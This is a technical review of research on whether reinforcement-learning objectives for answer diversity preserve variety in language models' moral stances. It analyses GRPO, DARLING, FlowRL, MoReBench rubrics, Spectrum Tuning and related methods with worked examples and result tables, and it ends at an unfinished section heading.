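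With more than two stances, the shares are no longer proportional to the rewards. Two stances with rewards of 0.9 would each settle at 50% and earn 0.45 per answer. A third stance with a reward of 0.4 could earn at most 0.4, however rare it was, so it would disappear.

The calculation assumes very large groups because an answer also affects the rewards of the others. A "no" makes every "yes" in its group more unusual, which raises the average that GRPO subtracts. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO consequently penalises answers for increasing the rewards of others in their group. Applying their theorem to the nurse example gives the following shares:

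| Answers per prompt | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% |
| 8 | 63% | 37% |
| Very many | 60% | 40% |

With two answers per prompt, GRPO cannot reward difference. If the answers agree, both products are zero. If they disagree, both have a D of 1, so the answer with the higher quality score gets the higher reward.

Gao and colleagues propose a correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. In the example, the average product is p(1 − p) × (0.9 + 0.6), which is largest at p = 0.5. Team-GRPO would therefore lead to equal shares, even if the rewards were 0.9 and 0.1. With only two stances, quality no longer affects how often each appears when DARLING's reward is maximised for the whole group.

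In their own experiment on NoveltyBench, a 9-billion-parameter model gave 4.33 distinct answers before training, 3.51 after GRPO with eight answers per prompt, and 4.55 after Team-GRPO. Their reward measured difference by embedding distance and gave duplicates full credit for quality, while DARLING gives an answer no reward if every other answer has the same meaning. This probably explains part of why GRPO reduced variety here but not in Li and colleagues' 8B model, which was trained with DARLING's reward.

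### When the classifier sorts answers differently

The 60/40 split requires clusters that match stances. Three invented variations on the group of eight show what happens when they do not.

A "yes" and a "no" can be worded similarly, for example when both say that other patients could get hurt. By NoveltyBench's rule, they should count as different, since someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. If the classifier groups all eight answers together, every product is zero and the "no" gains nothing. The outcome is worse if the classifier separates only one "yes" from the rest, perhaps because it adds advice about a form. That answer then earns 0.9, the six other "yes" answers earn 0.13 each, and the "no" earns only 0.09, so training makes the answer about the form more likely and the "no" less likely.

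**One verdict with different reasons.** Suppose that four of the "yes" answers appeal to patients' safety and three to honesty, and that the classifier separates them. The products are 0.51 for safety, 0.64 for honesty and 0.60 for "no", with an average of 0.57, so honesty gains the most and "no" gains slightly. Separating answers by reason rewards variety of moral reasoning, but it leaves less room for the minority verdict and can even eliminate it. In a very large group, the two kinds of "yes" would settle at 43% each and "no" at 14%. If the model learned a third distinct reason for "yes", with the same reward of 0.9, "no" would disappear, because each kind of "yes" would make up a third of the answers and earn 0.6, which is the most a "no" could earn even at its rarest.

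If the classifier treats all eight answers as different when seven say the same thing, measured diversity is perfect. Each answer gets a D of 1, so its product equals its quality reward. DARLING then works like training on quality alone, and "no" becomes rarer.

A classifier that makes occasional mistakes would have a milder effect. The next table assumes that the group of answers is very large and that the classifier judges each pair separately, with the same accuracy whether the two stances match or are opposed.

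| Accuracy on pairs | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 78% | 68% | 32% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% |

An accuracy of 78% would preserve most of the minority's share. But that figure comes from NoveltyBench's mixture of requests, and a classifier that separates jokes or recommendations well may be much less accurate on moral stances.

### Survey questions

No benchmark in Li and colleagues' experiments measures which positions a model takes on contested questions. Gao and colleagues tested GRPO on such questions, though with a different reward. They used GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country by giving the letter of one option. Its reward increased with the share of people in that country who chose that option and decreased with the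 share of other answers in the group that matched it.

The researchers measured error as the squared distance between the model's distribution and the survey's, on 510 questions that were not in the training data.

| Training | 2 answers per question | 8 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.077 |

With two answers per question, GRPO moved the model towards the majority's view and left it further from public opinion than before training. With eight, as in DARLING, the model ended up only slightly closer to public opinion than before training. Team-GRPO came much closer to the survey results because its reward included the share of the population giving each answer, which DARLING's reward does not. Each answer was a single letter, so the test also avoided the problem of recognising a stance.

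## A direct test on moral dilemmas

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained models to answer moral dilemmas in full prose instead of single letters. They compared FlowRL, which trains a model towards a whole distribution of good answers, with four methods that maximise reward. One of those four, DAPO, beat FlowRL in every comparison, although the researchers had expected FlowRL to do better because a dilemma can have several defensible answers. They concluded that alignment does not inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity.

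### Rubrics written by philosophers

The rewards came from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas, half of them public, each with its own rubric. A rubric is a set of criteria for judging the response to a particular prompt (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). In MoReBench, a judge marks each criterion as met or not met.

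Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote the 23,018 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. In 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises someone, such as a teacher thinking of leaving the profession. In the rest, the model makes the decision itself, for example as a judge choosing a prison sentence. Chiu and colleagues took many dilemmas from earlier collections and used a language model to make some of them harder by adding time pressure or conflicting loyalties.

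The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults. They were told to stay neutral between moral theories and to include only points that most good answers would make, leaving out any that belong to a single line of argument. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying morally relevant considerations, and 24% concern weighing them against each other.

A separate part of the benchmark, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five ethical theories. The model must argue from the theory named in the prompt:

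- **Act utilitarianism:** the right action has the best overall consequences for everyone affected.
- **Kantian deontology:** people must act only on principles that they could consistently want everyone to follow.
- **Aristotelian virtue ethics:** the right action is what a person of good character would do.
- **Scanlonian contractualism:** an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.
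- **Gauthierian contractarianism:** an action is right if it follows rules that self-interested bargainers would agree to.

Zhang and colleagues list care ethics and justice as fairness in place of the last two, which does not match the benchmark.

### From rubric to reward

In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition notices that Alex, the most reliable climber, has early signs of altitude sickness. Turning back would lose the season's only chance to collect data that might help treat hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's close friend, believes that they can go on safely. The rubric has 20 criteria, including these:

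| Criterion, in shortened form | Weight |
|---|---|
| Weighs at least two competing values | +3 |
| Explains that turning back could delay treatments that might save lives | +3 |
| Considers that a sick strong climber may mean danger for the others | +3 |
| Concedes that going on may respect Maya's wishes | +2 |
| States a clear conclusion | +3 |
| Claims that one option is universally correct | −3 |
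| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 |

Zhang and colleagues turned each rubric into a reward:

r = (positive weight met / total positive weight) − (negative weight met / total negative weight)

The result lies between −1 and 1. In the Himalayan rubric, the positive weights add up to 45 and the negative ones to 6. Four invented answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Positive weight met | Negative weight met | Reward |
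|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every consideration, then recommends turning back | 45 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Covers every consideration, then recommends going on | 45 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Recommends turning back and argues only from the team's safety | 21 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The safety argument, plus the claim that research never justifies endangering a person | 21 | 3 | −0.03 |

The two balanced answers earn the same reward, so this rubric doesn't favour either action. But it strongly favours answers that discuss the research, the funding, the reputations and Maya's wishes before reaching a verdict. An answer built on one consideration loses more than half of the reward, and one that applies a strict moral rule earns nothing.

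The penalty for the strict rule is larger than in the original benchmark. Chiu and colleagues combine positive and negative weights into a single total, here 51, so the claim about research would lower the score by 3/51, or 6% of the scale. Zhang and colleagues divide the negative weights by the total of the negative weights alone, which is much smaller, so the same claim lowers the score by 0.5 on a two-point scale, or 25%. The average rubric has only about two negative criteria, so penalties of this size are probably common.

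### A small judge

Training requires a score for every answer the model writes, and using GPT-5 as the judge would have been too slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues collected answers with varied styles and stances from several models and had GPT-5 mark them against the rubrics. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to reproduce those marks. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87.1% of the marks for the ordinary dilemmas and 69.2% for the theory part. Random yes-or-no guesses would agree about half the time, so the rewards for the theory part were much less reliable.

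GPT-5 is an imperfect substitute for a philosopher. When Chiu and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts, its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, was 77 in its worst category.

The small judge probably also produced the final scores. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, an ICML abstract that appears to describe the same study, mentions a training and evaluation pipeline built around a local judge. If so, a training method could raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes, and the method that optimises hardest would gain the most. Having GPT-5 or philosophers score the trained models' answers would have shown how much this affected the results.

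### Scores for two base models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Besides PPO and GRPO, they used two newer reward-maximising methods:

- **REINFORCE++** judges whether an answer is better than average by using statistics from the whole training batch, where GRPO uses only the answers to the same prompt.
- **DAPO** modifies GRPO by setting separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability, and by skipping prompts whose answers all earn the same reward.

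The table gives the average score for one answer per dilemma.

| Method | Qwen, dilemmas | Llama, dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

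In every comparison, DAPO beat FlowRL, and FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO. REINFORCE++ was clearly ahead of FlowRL only for Qwen on the ordinary dilemmas. Averaging the scores of eight answers per dilemma changed no figure by more than 0.05. The results table has no margins of error, so a small gap, such as the 0.02 between DAPO and FlowRL for Llama on the theories, could be due to chance.

All the reward-maximising methods raised the theory scores. A model that could argue in only one way would score badly when the prompt named a different theory, so training that maximises reward can apparently improve a model's ability to use several theories on request. However, someone who asks about a dilemma without naming a theory may still get the same kind of argument every time.

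### What the averages measure

Zhang and colleagues define diversity as finding varied high-reward solutions to the same problem, but their scores are averages of rubric points, which don't measure how much the answers vary. Eight answers that all recommend turning back get the same average as four that recommend turning back and four that recommend going on, if the two sets earn the same points.

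An average score can even favour the model with less varied answers. Suppose a dilemma has two kinds of answer, with rewards of 0.7 and 0.6. A model that always gives the higher-scoring kind averages 0.70, while one that gives both in proportion to their rewards averages 0.65 because it keeps both positions. Zhang and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that FlowRL uses capacity on lower-reward answers that add less to the final score. If some of those answers express a minority view, preserving that view lowers the score.

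Variety can help a model solve mathematics problems, but on the dilemmas a model can earn most of the rubric points with a single thorough format. FlowRL's lower score is therefore weak evidence about whether moral answers should vary. A direct test would count the different positions among each model's eight answers before and after training, much as Slocum and colleagues measured the spread of positions on the Political Compass.

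### FlowRL against four different methods

The study tested only one distribution-matching method, FlowRL, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. FlowRL's ranking depends on which reward-maximising method it is compared with. On the ordinary dilemmas with Qwen, DAPO led PPO by 0.16 but FlowRL by only 0.07. FlowRL also scored above the average of the four reward-maximising methods in every column of the table. DAPO did well, but the results don't show that maximising reward is generally better than matching a distribution.

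DAPO is also an awkward example of a method without a diversity mechanism. It lets an update raise the probability of an unlikely token further than GRPO would, a change its developers made to keep entropy from collapsing. FlowRL's target, before length normalisation, is the same as in ordinary training with a KL penalty. The two methods may therefore differ less in how much they encourage variety than their labels suggest.

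FlowRL's implementation also has known weaknesses. GFlowRL added five points in mathematics, and a similar gain on this test could have closed much of the gap with DAPO. The comparison did not include methods that explicitly reward different answers, such as DARLING or inverse probability scaling.

### Criteria that favour one kind of argument

Chiu and colleagues tested whether their rubrics favour one verdict. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote equally careful arguments for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that a well-argued minority verdict can earn as many points as a majority one.

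However, the experts on both sides followed the same instructions, which were to weigh competing values, acknowledge complexity, show humility about the trade-offs and avoid committing to any moral theory. The test therefore shows that the rubrics are fair to opposite verdicts when both come from balanced arguments. It does not cover arguments from a single principle, like the strict rule in the Himalayan example.

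Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that many of the benchmark's criteria are narrower than its own instructions allow. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against the rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, and a second model reviewed the proposed changes. After they rewrote 44% of the criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

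Some of that rise was inevitable because broader criteria are easier to meet. A language model also decided which criteria were too narrow. But criteria that require one line of argument would also help explain why high-reward answers look alike, since every answer has to include that argument to earn full marks.

Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics captured 86% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, but its ordinary answers scored only 54%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 83% and 58%. Even small models can evidently identify most of the relevant considerations, but they leave many out of any one answer. Much of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore come from models learning to include more considerations in every answer, which would make each answer more thorough but the set of answers more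 uniform.

The reward also gives no credit for considerations that the philosophers left out. On 100 dilemmas, chosen because the human rubrics seemed to contain the most unique points, rubrics from 11 models included 5,748 points missing from the human rubrics. The human rubrics included 2,542 points missing from the models' rubrics. Many of the models' additions concerned how to frame or explain a decision, but others concerned deception or respect for a person's dignity.

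Length may also have contributed to the gains. Chiu and colleagues warn that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, and they report a second version of the score that corrects for length. Zhang and colleagues' reward does not correct for it.

### A map of high-reward answers

To find out why FlowRL had no advantage, Zhang and colleagues compared moral dilemmas with problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For each question, they converted 500 high-reward answers to embeddings and plotted them on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that tries to place texts with similar embeddings close together.

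In all six published cases, the mathematical solutions formed several separate clusters, which the researchers interpret as different strategies. The moral answers gathered tightly in one region. The researchers conclude that moral rewards tend to have a single peak, so a method that seeks the highest reward loses little by ignoring answers with lower rewards.

The map has several weaknesses as evidence for this. Its embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is small, with 22.7 million parameters and 384 numbers per text, according to Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2*. By default, it ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 English words, according to the documentation luciancap001 quotes in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. The experts' arguments for MoReBench were about 500 words long, and models often put their verdict at the end. Unless Zhang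 and colleagues changed the setting, two long answers with opposite verdicts could have almost the same embedding because the model never processed the verdicts.

Even when a verdict falls within the limit, embeddings often separate topics better than positions, as Sparacino and colleagues found with arguments for and against a claim. All answers about the Himalayan expedition mention Alex, Maya, the weather and the data. They can be close together on a map because they discuss the same things in similar terms, even if they disagree about whether to turn back.

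t-SNE adds another difficulty because it preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. The size of a cluster and the gaps between clusters can depend on the method's settings. An average distance between the original embeddings, which many of the other diversity studies report, would have been easier to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped only high-reward answers, and a rubric that requires the same points from everyone will select similar texts. The paper does not specify which models wrote the 500 answers. If training had already narrowed the range of answers those models gave, the map would reflect that, and there could be other high-reward answers that the models no longer gave.

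### The fashion blogger

In the paper's case study, a brand gives a fashion blogger an unreleased dress. A positive review would bring major career opportunities, but the dress is poor. The blogger must choose between praising it and exposing its flaws. Exposing them would protect readers' trust but could damage the relationship with the brand.

Zhang and colleagues published summaries of two answers each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six answers describe the situation, list the advantages and disadvantages of both options, and then recommend a compromise.

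| Method | Recommendation in answer 1 | Recommendation in answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | Post an authentic, professional review and give the brand private feedback | Post an honest, constructive review and ask about a replacement or return |
| DAPO | Contact the brand first, then post a candid review with suggestions | Post a mixed but truthful review and contact the PR manager |
| REINFORCE++ | Keep records, contact the PR manager and post a truthful critique | Disclose the relationship, criticise constructively and ask about a return or exchange |

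The six recommendations differ in details, such as whether to contact the brand before publishing. None suggests accepting the brand's offer, or returning the dress and writing nothing. The reasons are also much the same, weighing readers' trust against career benefits, with backlash or legal trouble as an additional risk. The answers vary in wording but hardly at all in stance or moral reasoning, to use the same distinctions as for the nurse's dilemma.

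Zhang and colleagues describe this as the appearance of many perspectives "without substantive diversity". They take it as further evidence that moral tasks do not need diversity-seeking algorithms. The same six answers would fit the opposite explanation equally well, that training removed variety and FlowRL failed to protect it. Answers from the untrained models would help decide between the two, but the case study includes none.

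Six answers are also too few to rule out a minority view. If every method recommended something else 20% of the time, all six answers would still give the majority recommendation in 26% of samples. FlowRL's two answers would both give it in 64%.

### Whether good moral answers converge

Zhang and colleagues believe that good moral answers cluster because only a limited number of ethical approaches are appropriate. This is plausible in the blogger's case. An honest but tactful review avoids misleading readers and gives the brand a chance to respond, so it meets more of the concerns on both sides than praise or exposure would. Many thoughtful people would probably recommend it, and if a hundred advisers did so independently, their agreement would not be mode collapse. A model that praised the dress one time in five for the sake of variety would be giving worse advice.

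The blogger's dilemma is a poor test of this explanation because it allows a compromise. In another MoReBench dilemma, a federal judge must sentence a chief executive who stole $50 million from employees' pension funds. The only options are five years, which may be too lenient to deter others, and 25 years, which has a 70% chance of being overturned and might then lead to no prison time. If the trained models all chose the same sentence for the same reason, their convergence would be harder to attribute to a preference for the middle ground.

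If only one verdict could be defended well, arguments for the other should have scored lower on average in Chiu and colleagues' test with opposite conclusions. They did not, so for many dilemmas the reward seems to have at least two peaks, one for each verdict, even if the answers at both use the same format.

As in the earlier cases of equal rewards, training could then preserve or widen the reference model's imbalance between the two verdicts. A model could end up giving one verdict nearly every time, even though it is no better than the other, and its MoReBench scores would not fall.

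### Different rewards

Zhang and colleagues qualify their conclusion by noting that few moral benchmarks suit this kind of training, that researchers have not agreed on a definition of diversity, and that the results depend on how the reward is built. In the ICML abstract, they also warn that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment". They argue that researchers should find out whether a particular evaluator creates one peak or several before deciding that a task needs a diversity-preserving method.

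Developers can change how much variety training encourages by changing the reward. *MoralReason* (2025) used GRPO, an ordinary reward-maximising method, on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios with reasoning written from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical perspectives. The reward depended on both the decision and whether the reasoning followed the chosen framework. It therefore favours arguing like a utilitarian in one case and a deontologist in another, because an all-purpose balanced answer would receive only part of the reward.

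*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains a model towards the distribution of human values recorded for each question, instead of rewarding particular frameworks. If 70% of people thought that the blogger should publish an honest review and 30% thought that she should return the dress and stay silent, a model that always recommended the review would fail to match this distribution, even if its answers scored highly on the rubric.

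## Whether the measured gains include moral stance

Training a model on recorded human values directly rewards variety of opinion. Most diversity objectives reward some other kind of variety, and their developers usually measured the kind of variety that the objective rewards.

| Objective | What it rewards | What the researchers measured | Prompts | Stance or moral reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
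| MARA | Equal probability for all good answers | Word sequences, embeddings, distinct answers | Random numbers, creative writing, drug design | No |
| Soft Preference Learning | Entropy of whole answers | Embeddings, rated disagreement, solved problems, calibration | General chat, mathematics, facts, political statements | Spread of agreement, but not reasons |
| DivPO | Unusual answers above a quality threshold | Different words and attributes | Personas, stories, general requests | No |
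| DIVE | Varied sets of correct solutions | Word sequences, embeddings, chains of equations | Mathematics | No |
| DDPO and DORPO | Good stories unlike the others | Embeddings of meaning and style, readers' judgements | Story prompts from Reddit | No |
| Creative Preference Optimization | Diversity, novelty, surprise and quality | The same signals, readers' choices | Creativity tests | No |
| Diverse, not Short | Less predictable wording at equal length | Vocabulary, different attributes | Stories, personas, word lists | No |
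| GDPO | Answers in proportion to reward | Embeddings, win rates | General chat, summaries | No |
| FlowRL | Answers in proportion to exponentiated reward | Accuracy, rated differences in method, rubric points | Mathematics, code, moral dilemmas | Points for each answer's reasoning, but not variety |
| GFlowRL | The same as FlowRL | Accuracy, rated differences in method | Mathematics | No |
| Inverse probability scaling | Outcomes in proportion to reward | Valid hypotheses found | Diagrams, blocks, formulas | No |
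| DARLING | Quality multiplied by difference in meaning | Distinct answers, win rates, solved problems | General chat, creative writing, mathematics | No |
| Team-GRPO | Each answer's effect on the group's reward | Distinct answers, distance from survey results | Open-ended requests, opinion surveys | Shares of survey options, but not reasons |

Only the experiments with Soft Preference Learning and Team-GRPO recorded how a model divided its answers between positions on contested questions. No experiment measured how varied a model's moral reasoning was. Zhang and colleagues studied moral dilemmas, but they averaged rubric points.

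Team-GRPO's reward on the survey questions included the survey results, so that experiment could not show whether variety learned on other tasks carries over to opinions. Soft Preference Learning does test this, because its model was trained on general chat and then took a wider range of positions on political statements, but the evidence comes from one small model.

### Why variety might carry over

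Slocum and colleagues argue that preference training narrows opinions, word choice and problem-solving for the same reason, which is that it exaggerates any majority among raters. In their example, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, ordinary training would favour classical methods by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. It would exaggerate a 60/40 split over euthanasia by the same amount. An objective that removes this cause should therefore restore variety in opinions as well as solutions, even if its developers never mention opinions.

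A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model answers a moral question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, with each answer spread evenly over 100 wordings. A global temperature of 2 takes the square root of each wording's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the odds of "yes" to "no" fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and "no" rises to 25%. But if "yes" had 900 wordings and "no" had 100, all 1,000 wordings would already be equally likely, and raising the temperature would leave "no" at 10%.

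There are three main reasons to doubt that the gains in variety extend to moral stance. Models may be able to vary their wording more easily than their opinions, reward models may give lower scores to unusual views, and the training data may contain little moral disagreement.

### Wording as a cheaper source of variety

A model can satisfy a general reward for variety by rewording the same answer, as Li and colleagues found when they rewarded rare word sequences. This problem therefore applies most to objectives based on words or probabilities, and less to DARLING's classifier.

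A large survey also suggests that more random text doesn't necessarily express more varied values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday requests. The responses differed on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the side of secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

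Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 did not consistently widen the range of values the models expressed. The test used finished models and moderate temperatures, so an objective that acts during training could do better. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that more varied wording brings more varied values.

Models' arguments can also stay varied when other kinds of variety are lost. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used compression to measure how repetitive models' arguments for particular values were before and after ordinary alignment. On a set of everyday dilemmas, repetition hardly changed for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and Mistral 7B's arguments became slightly more varied. Compression detects repeated text, not repeated principles, so this is weak evidence about moral reasoning. But it does count against the idea that preference training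 narrows everything to the same degree.

### How reward models score minority views

DivPO and DARLING are less likely to preserve minority moral views if the reward model gives those views low scores.

Elle used reward models to score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into shares that add up to one and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward models matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well than most others. Prompting a reward model to adopt a group's perspective did not remove these biases.

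These results do not directly measure a penalty on minority views. A moral view held by 5% of every demographic group would not show up in a comparison between groups. The shares also depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score makes the resulting distribution more concentrated.

The preference for secular answers in *EVALUESTEER* comes closer to direct evidence, but whether secular values are a minority position varies by country. *MoReBench* gives opposite conclusions similar scores, which is evidence against this, but philosophers wrote its rubrics, and an ordinary reward model may score them differently.

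Limited evidence suggests that reward models' leanings do not simply follow majority opinion. A quality threshold could therefore exclude some minority views and favour others. A more direct test would compare a reward model's scores on equally well-written arguments for common and rare moral views.

### Moral disagreement in the training data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout training. They sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic.

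Supervised training on examples had the largest effect on stance. On immigration, WildChat examples raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Later preference training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback usually changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call these later changes minimal, which understates some of them. For example, SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

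They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the chosen and rejected answers usually differed in style and seldom in stance. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was always the chosen one, DPO raised the Llama model's supportive share on immigration by 53 points, though PPO left it unchanged. Preference training can therefore shift a model's opinions when the paired answers differ in stance. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, as did the developers of GDPO, so their training data contained few contrasts in stance.

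Even with everyday prompts, people's moral and religious views can affect which answer they prefer. In an example from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one person would prefer words about faith while another would prefer secular comfort. If every sampled answer is secular, this difference cannot appear in the data. The lack of moral variety in the data may therefore come more from the answers than from the prompts.

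Models trained on data that contains disagreement can also become more one-sided than that data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built training sets in which one group's answer appeared in from 0% to 100% of examples, depending on the set. Supervised training, DPO and GRPO all exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it also weakened when models reasoned before answering.

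After supervised training had made a model favour one party, another round of supervised training on a balanced dataset restored equal agreement with both, but DPO on the same data left the model close to its earlier position. None of these experiments used a diversity objective, but they suggest that a developer who adds one late in training may have to overcome a lean from an earlier stage.

### Spectrum Tuning

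*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison of opinions before and after training for variety. Its method trains a model, without a reward, on more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, including individuals' survey answers, poems and random draws from known distributions. Each training example contains a description of a task followed by several outputs in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. The first output must be predicted from the description alone, so the model does best by giving every possible output its correct probability.

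The researchers compared each model's distribution of answers with people's answers to GlobalOpinionQA, which they had kept out of training. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | Pretrained | Ordinary instruction tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
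| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched public opinion much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models did, and slightly better than pretrained models in two of three cases. Spectrum Tuning also increased variety on other tasks. Given only a description, Gemma produced 40.5 different valid outputs in 100 attempts after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

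The two gains came together, but the training data included opinions, so the experiment does not show that training for variety in poems or random numbers would also produce variety in moral views. One comparison suggests that the subject of the data matters. After the same training on tasks about knowledge and ability, the average divergence across seven datasets was 0.111, worse than the pretrained models' 0.083. Training on an equally small set of the varied tasks gave 0.086, and training on the full set gave 0.069.

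### Rewarding several perspectives in one answer

Some objectives directly reward differences of opinion. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a model to present several views in a single answer. "Overton" refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time.

Their data describe social situations, each with at least five perspectives based on values, rights and duties. A language model wrote the perspectives, and people reviewed them. The trained model lists perspectives and then summarises them. Its reward has three parts:

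- up to 1.5 for covering the reference perspectives
- up to 0.3 for avoiding repetition within the list
- up to 0.2 for the correct format.

An embedding model matches the perspectives in an answer to the references. Perspectives on the same situation share many words, which can make different arguments look alike, so the program masks frequent words from the prompt. It accepts a pair only if each perspective is the other's closest match, and it uses each reference once. Without this matching rule, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's coverage score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

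Across all the test situations, which came from the same collection as the training data, training raised that model's coverage score from 16.6 to 46.7. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when a prompt asked it for several perspectives. On an outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the best trained model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen (0.441 against 0.428).

Without a penalty for repetition, answers kept getting longer, because extra text could earn more credit for coverage. But when Fu and colleagues gave the penalty as much weight as coverage, the coverage score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

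This method comes closer to rewarding variety of moral reasoning than any objective in the first table. But it rewards variety within each answer, so a model could receive the full reward by giving everyone the same list of perspectives.

### Several reward functions instead of one

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward with a distribution over reward functions. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), can treat each function as one account of what people want. The model writes n answers, and the main version maximises

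J(π) = E[max over i of R(yᵢ)]

where the average is over both the reward functions R and the sets of answers. Only the best answer counts for each function, so a set does well if it contains something good for every function. An entropy bonus gives some probability to every answer, however bad. This objective has no separate bonus for variety, so it gives no credit to an answer that is bad by every function's standard.

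Suppose each reward function approves of one moral position in any wording, and its weight is the share of people who hold that position. The number of wordings then no longer matters. Applying the paper's formula gives these ideal shares:

| Share of people with each view | 2 answers per prompt | 8 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 55%, 45% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 67%, 33%, 0% | 41%, 35%, 24% |

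With two views and two answers, the model matches the population exactly. But with three views and two answers, the 10% view disappears, because an answer expressing it would more often take a place that another view could fill. With eight answers, all three views appear, and their shares move closer to equal.

Two experiments tested ROSA on number sequences and mathematics solutions, not on opinions. In the first, two reward functions scored a model's number sequences in exactly opposite ways. The model learned nothing from ordinary training because the rewards cancelled out, and multiplying them by a diversity bonus did not help. With ROSA, it learned to satisfy both reward functions. In the second experiment, a model trained with ROSA produced solutions of four preferred lengths without losing accuracy.

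A developer would still need suitable reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes fitting a set of them to disagreements between annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, functions with 70% of the total weight should score the preferred answer higher. The method needs no demographic labels, which is useful because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree. But some of the functions it finds may represent tastes in length or style, as ordinary preference data do.

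### A stance measure in DivPO or DARLING

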